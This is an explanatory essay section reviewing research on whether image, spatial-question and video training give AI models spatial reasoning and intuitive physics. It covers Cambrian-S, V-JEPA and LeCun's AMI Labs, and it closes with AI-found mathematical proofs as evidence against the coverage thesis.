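Written reasoning may suit spatial problems less well. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter model on questions about the direction of one object from another. The version trained to give only answers scored 41%. Three versions trained to write out their reasoning before answering scored between 17% and 32%, although they wrote over a thousand tokens per answer. Cai and colleagues found that long written reasoning about space often contradicted itself. These results may reflect the examples of reasoning they used more than reasoning in general, since *MultihopSpatial* reports that reasoning models consistently did better than those that answered immediately.

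### Training on images

Training on images might teach a model things about the world that it could use when answering in text. To test this, researchers give the same written questions to a text-only model and a version of it also trained on images. Yang and colleagues compared 30 models and found that the image-trained ones did not outperform the text-only ones overall on questions about the senses.

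Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared text-only language models with models also trained on images, testing their knowledge of categories, such as that a spaniel is a dog. The image-trained models often answered written questions better, but further tests showed no significant difference between the two groups' knowledge of the categories. Training on images apparently helped the models use knowledge they already had.

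*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a task that is much easier as a picture than as text. Training on images didn't help the models with the text version. They had learned to use visual features when a picture was present, but not to "*think* visually about text". A further round of training, in which the models learned from their own outputs, helped them use what they had learned from images when working with text.

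Images therefore probably explain little of the improvement on written common-sense tests. But in most of these comparisons, developers added images to a model that had already learned from text. A model trained on both from the start might connect them better.

### Adding spatial questions

Some researchers think models are bad at spatial reasoning mainly because their training data contains so little of it. Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues review this work in *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They point out that even if adding spatial data helps, the model's design and training method may matter too.

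*Cambrian-S* tested the effect of spatial data directly by training four versions of a model on about 590,000 questions, generated by programs from videos and pictures of rooms and robots. The versions differed in how much general image and video training they had already received.

| General training so far | VSI-Bench before spatial questions | VSI-Bench after |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images with text | 21% | 57% |
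| Plus questions about images | 26% | 67% |
| Plus 429,000 video examples | 29% | 69% |
| Plus 3 million video examples instead | 36% | 69% |

All the general training together added about 14 points, while training on the spatial questions added between 34 and 41, so targeted data clearly mattered more for this test. The spatial training also lowered the score of the version in the last row from 63% to 54% on a general video test, although mixing general examples with the spatial ones prevented most of this loss.

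Much of the gain may have come from training data that resembled the test. The new training questions were similar to those in VSI-Bench, and the three sources that helped most on their own were the collections from which VSI-Bench takes its videos, though the researchers used different videos from those collections. Training on simulated rooms from one program raised the score by only 8 points, compared with 28 for the best single source.

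Cai and colleagues used far more data, training models of two sizes on the same set of about 8.5 million questions. MindCube tests whether a model can work out a scene from a few views of it. Experts wrote each MMSI question by hand.

| Test | Guessing | 2 billion parameters, before and after | 8 billion parameters, before and after | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 34% | 33% → 64% | 42% → 69% | 79% |
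| MindCube | 33% | 38% → 42% | 42% → 86% | 95% |
| MMSI | 25% | 27% → 34% | 28% → 43% | 97% |

On MindCube, the two models were 4 points apart before the training and 44 points apart after. The larger model needed the extra data to do well, but the same data hardly helped the smaller one, so the gain can't be divided into a share from size and a share from data. But on VSI-Bench, the smaller model gained slightly more than the larger one.

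The MindCube result also partly reflects guessing. The training data included practice questions for that test, and the larger model still scored 53% without the images. The larger model gained much less on MMSI, whose human-written questions probably resembled the training data least.

### Filling gaps or learning a general skill?

If LeCun's argument to Manyika about the long tail of questions is right, higher scores mostly show that developers have filled more gaps in the training data. Ilya Sutskever has argued that predicting text well requires understanding the world, but he made a related criticism in autumn 2025, saying that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

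Sutskever's two positions are compatible, because a model may learn a great deal about the world but need far more examples than a person to learn each thing. People learn to judge directions without answering half a million questions about rooms, although they have years of practice walking around in them.

Several results support the opposing view, that filling enough different gaps in the training data produces a general skill. The largest *Cambrian-S* model improved at route planning without being trained on it. Cai and colleagues found that training a model only to match first-person views with views from outside helped it find paths through mazes. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that training a small model on 30 kinds of spatial question raised its scores on three other tests by 5 to 12 points.

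But the skills often fail to carry over. When Cai and colleagues gave the largest *Cambrian-S* model seven other spatial tests, it scored within five points of guessing on four of them. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, models with special spatial training did no better than general models of the same size at reasoning from written descriptions of scenes. More varied training data can also make performance worse. In *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence*, models got worse at locating objects in one collection of pictures after training on several collections, apparently because different cameras made the same distances look different.

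*Cambrian-S* also tested its model on long videos made by joining tours of different homes. The model's score for remembering where four out-of-place objects had appeared fell from 38% on ten-minute videos to 6% on hour-long ones, and its score for counting objects across all the rooms was close to zero. The paper concluded that more data alone could never fix this, which is a lot to infer from one kind of model.

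The *Cambrian-S* tests also have a flaw. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) describes a simple program that looks at each frame separately and gets almost everything right on the memory test. The *Cambrian-S* researchers' special method for improving counting relied largely on the videos never returning to the same room. The model's failures may therefore have more to do with handling long videos than with understanding space.

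Researchers could distinguish gap-filling from general skill by giving each new generation of models tests that didn't exist when the models were trained. If developers are only filling gaps, scores on each new test should start low and rise after developers begin training models for it. If models are gaining a general skill, first scores on new tests should also rise from one generation to the next. The tests would need to be equally difficult and ask different kinds of question, since the training data may already cover a new test with a familiar format well.

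### Learning physics from video

LeCun's alternative is to train models to predict what happens in video. Predicting every pixel doesn't work well, he says, because most details are unpredictable. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on someone's hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not exactly which way. He therefore proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which a model learns an abstract representation of its input and makes predictions about that representation. V-JEPA, the video version, learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a video.

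In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) measured V-JEPA's prediction error on impossible events. The model scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, tests where guessing gets 50%. The other video and language models they tested did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA was not trained for these tests, although the researchers chose the settings that gave each model its best results.

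They also varied the size of the model and its training data. A 115-million-parameter version still scored over 85% on IntPhys. Accuracy stayed above 70% on every principle in the test when they cut the unique video from about 15 years to 128 hours but kept the total amount of training the same. The kind of video mattered more. Training on tutorials for tasks such as cooking gave the best results, while models trained on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

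V-JEPA also scored close to chance on tests of collisions and of whether objects can pass through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, which would be a coverage problem. But they also suggest that the model may see too few frames per second, or may need to handle objects itself, and they didn't test these explanations separately.

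More video has not solved the problem so far. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* compares models on the more realistic IntPhys 2. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on over 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours scored 54%. The researchers also trained a model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children, and it scored 50%. They suggest that children may learn physics partly by connecting their own movements with what they see. But 472 hours is only about 3% of a four-year-old's waking life, so the experiment can't show that a child's full visual experience would not be enough.

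### LeCun's programme at AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In July 2026, he was still calling large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI is building models that predict how an action will change the world, so that a machine can compare plans before acting. It intends them for factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare.

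The best models in Ferrara's chain-reaction test usually predicted the deciding person's fate correctly, even without hints. LeCun therefore overstated the case when he told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He now estimates that a small child sees roughly as many bytes of data as a large model reads, down from his earlier estimate of fifty times as many, so his argument now depends more on the kind of data than on the amount.

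The most promising recent result for his approach comes from a model that learns about actions as well as images. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) reports that this model succeeded at 90% of planning tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, compared with 29% for earlier JEPA models, and at 46% of tasks that require many steps, up from 11%. These results only compare JEPA models with each other. To show that JEPA models learn common sense better than language models do, researchers would have to train both on the same experience and test them on unfamiliar situations.

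### Proofs that nobody had written

LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks manipulating symbols is a large part of reasoning. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), using software that checks every step. In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). Nobody had solved either problem before, so the training data can't have contained the answers, or solutions that a model could adapt by swapping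 a few terms. This refutes the strong coverage thesis, which says that models fail on problems without close variants in their training data. The proofs are much weaker evidence about everyday reasoning. A mathematical problem includes its assumptions, and software can reject a faulty proof, so a model can fail thousands of times before it succeeds, and developers can train it on any number of automatically checked problems. Someone asking whether to walk to the car wash doesn't mention that the car has to be there, and no software checks the answer.
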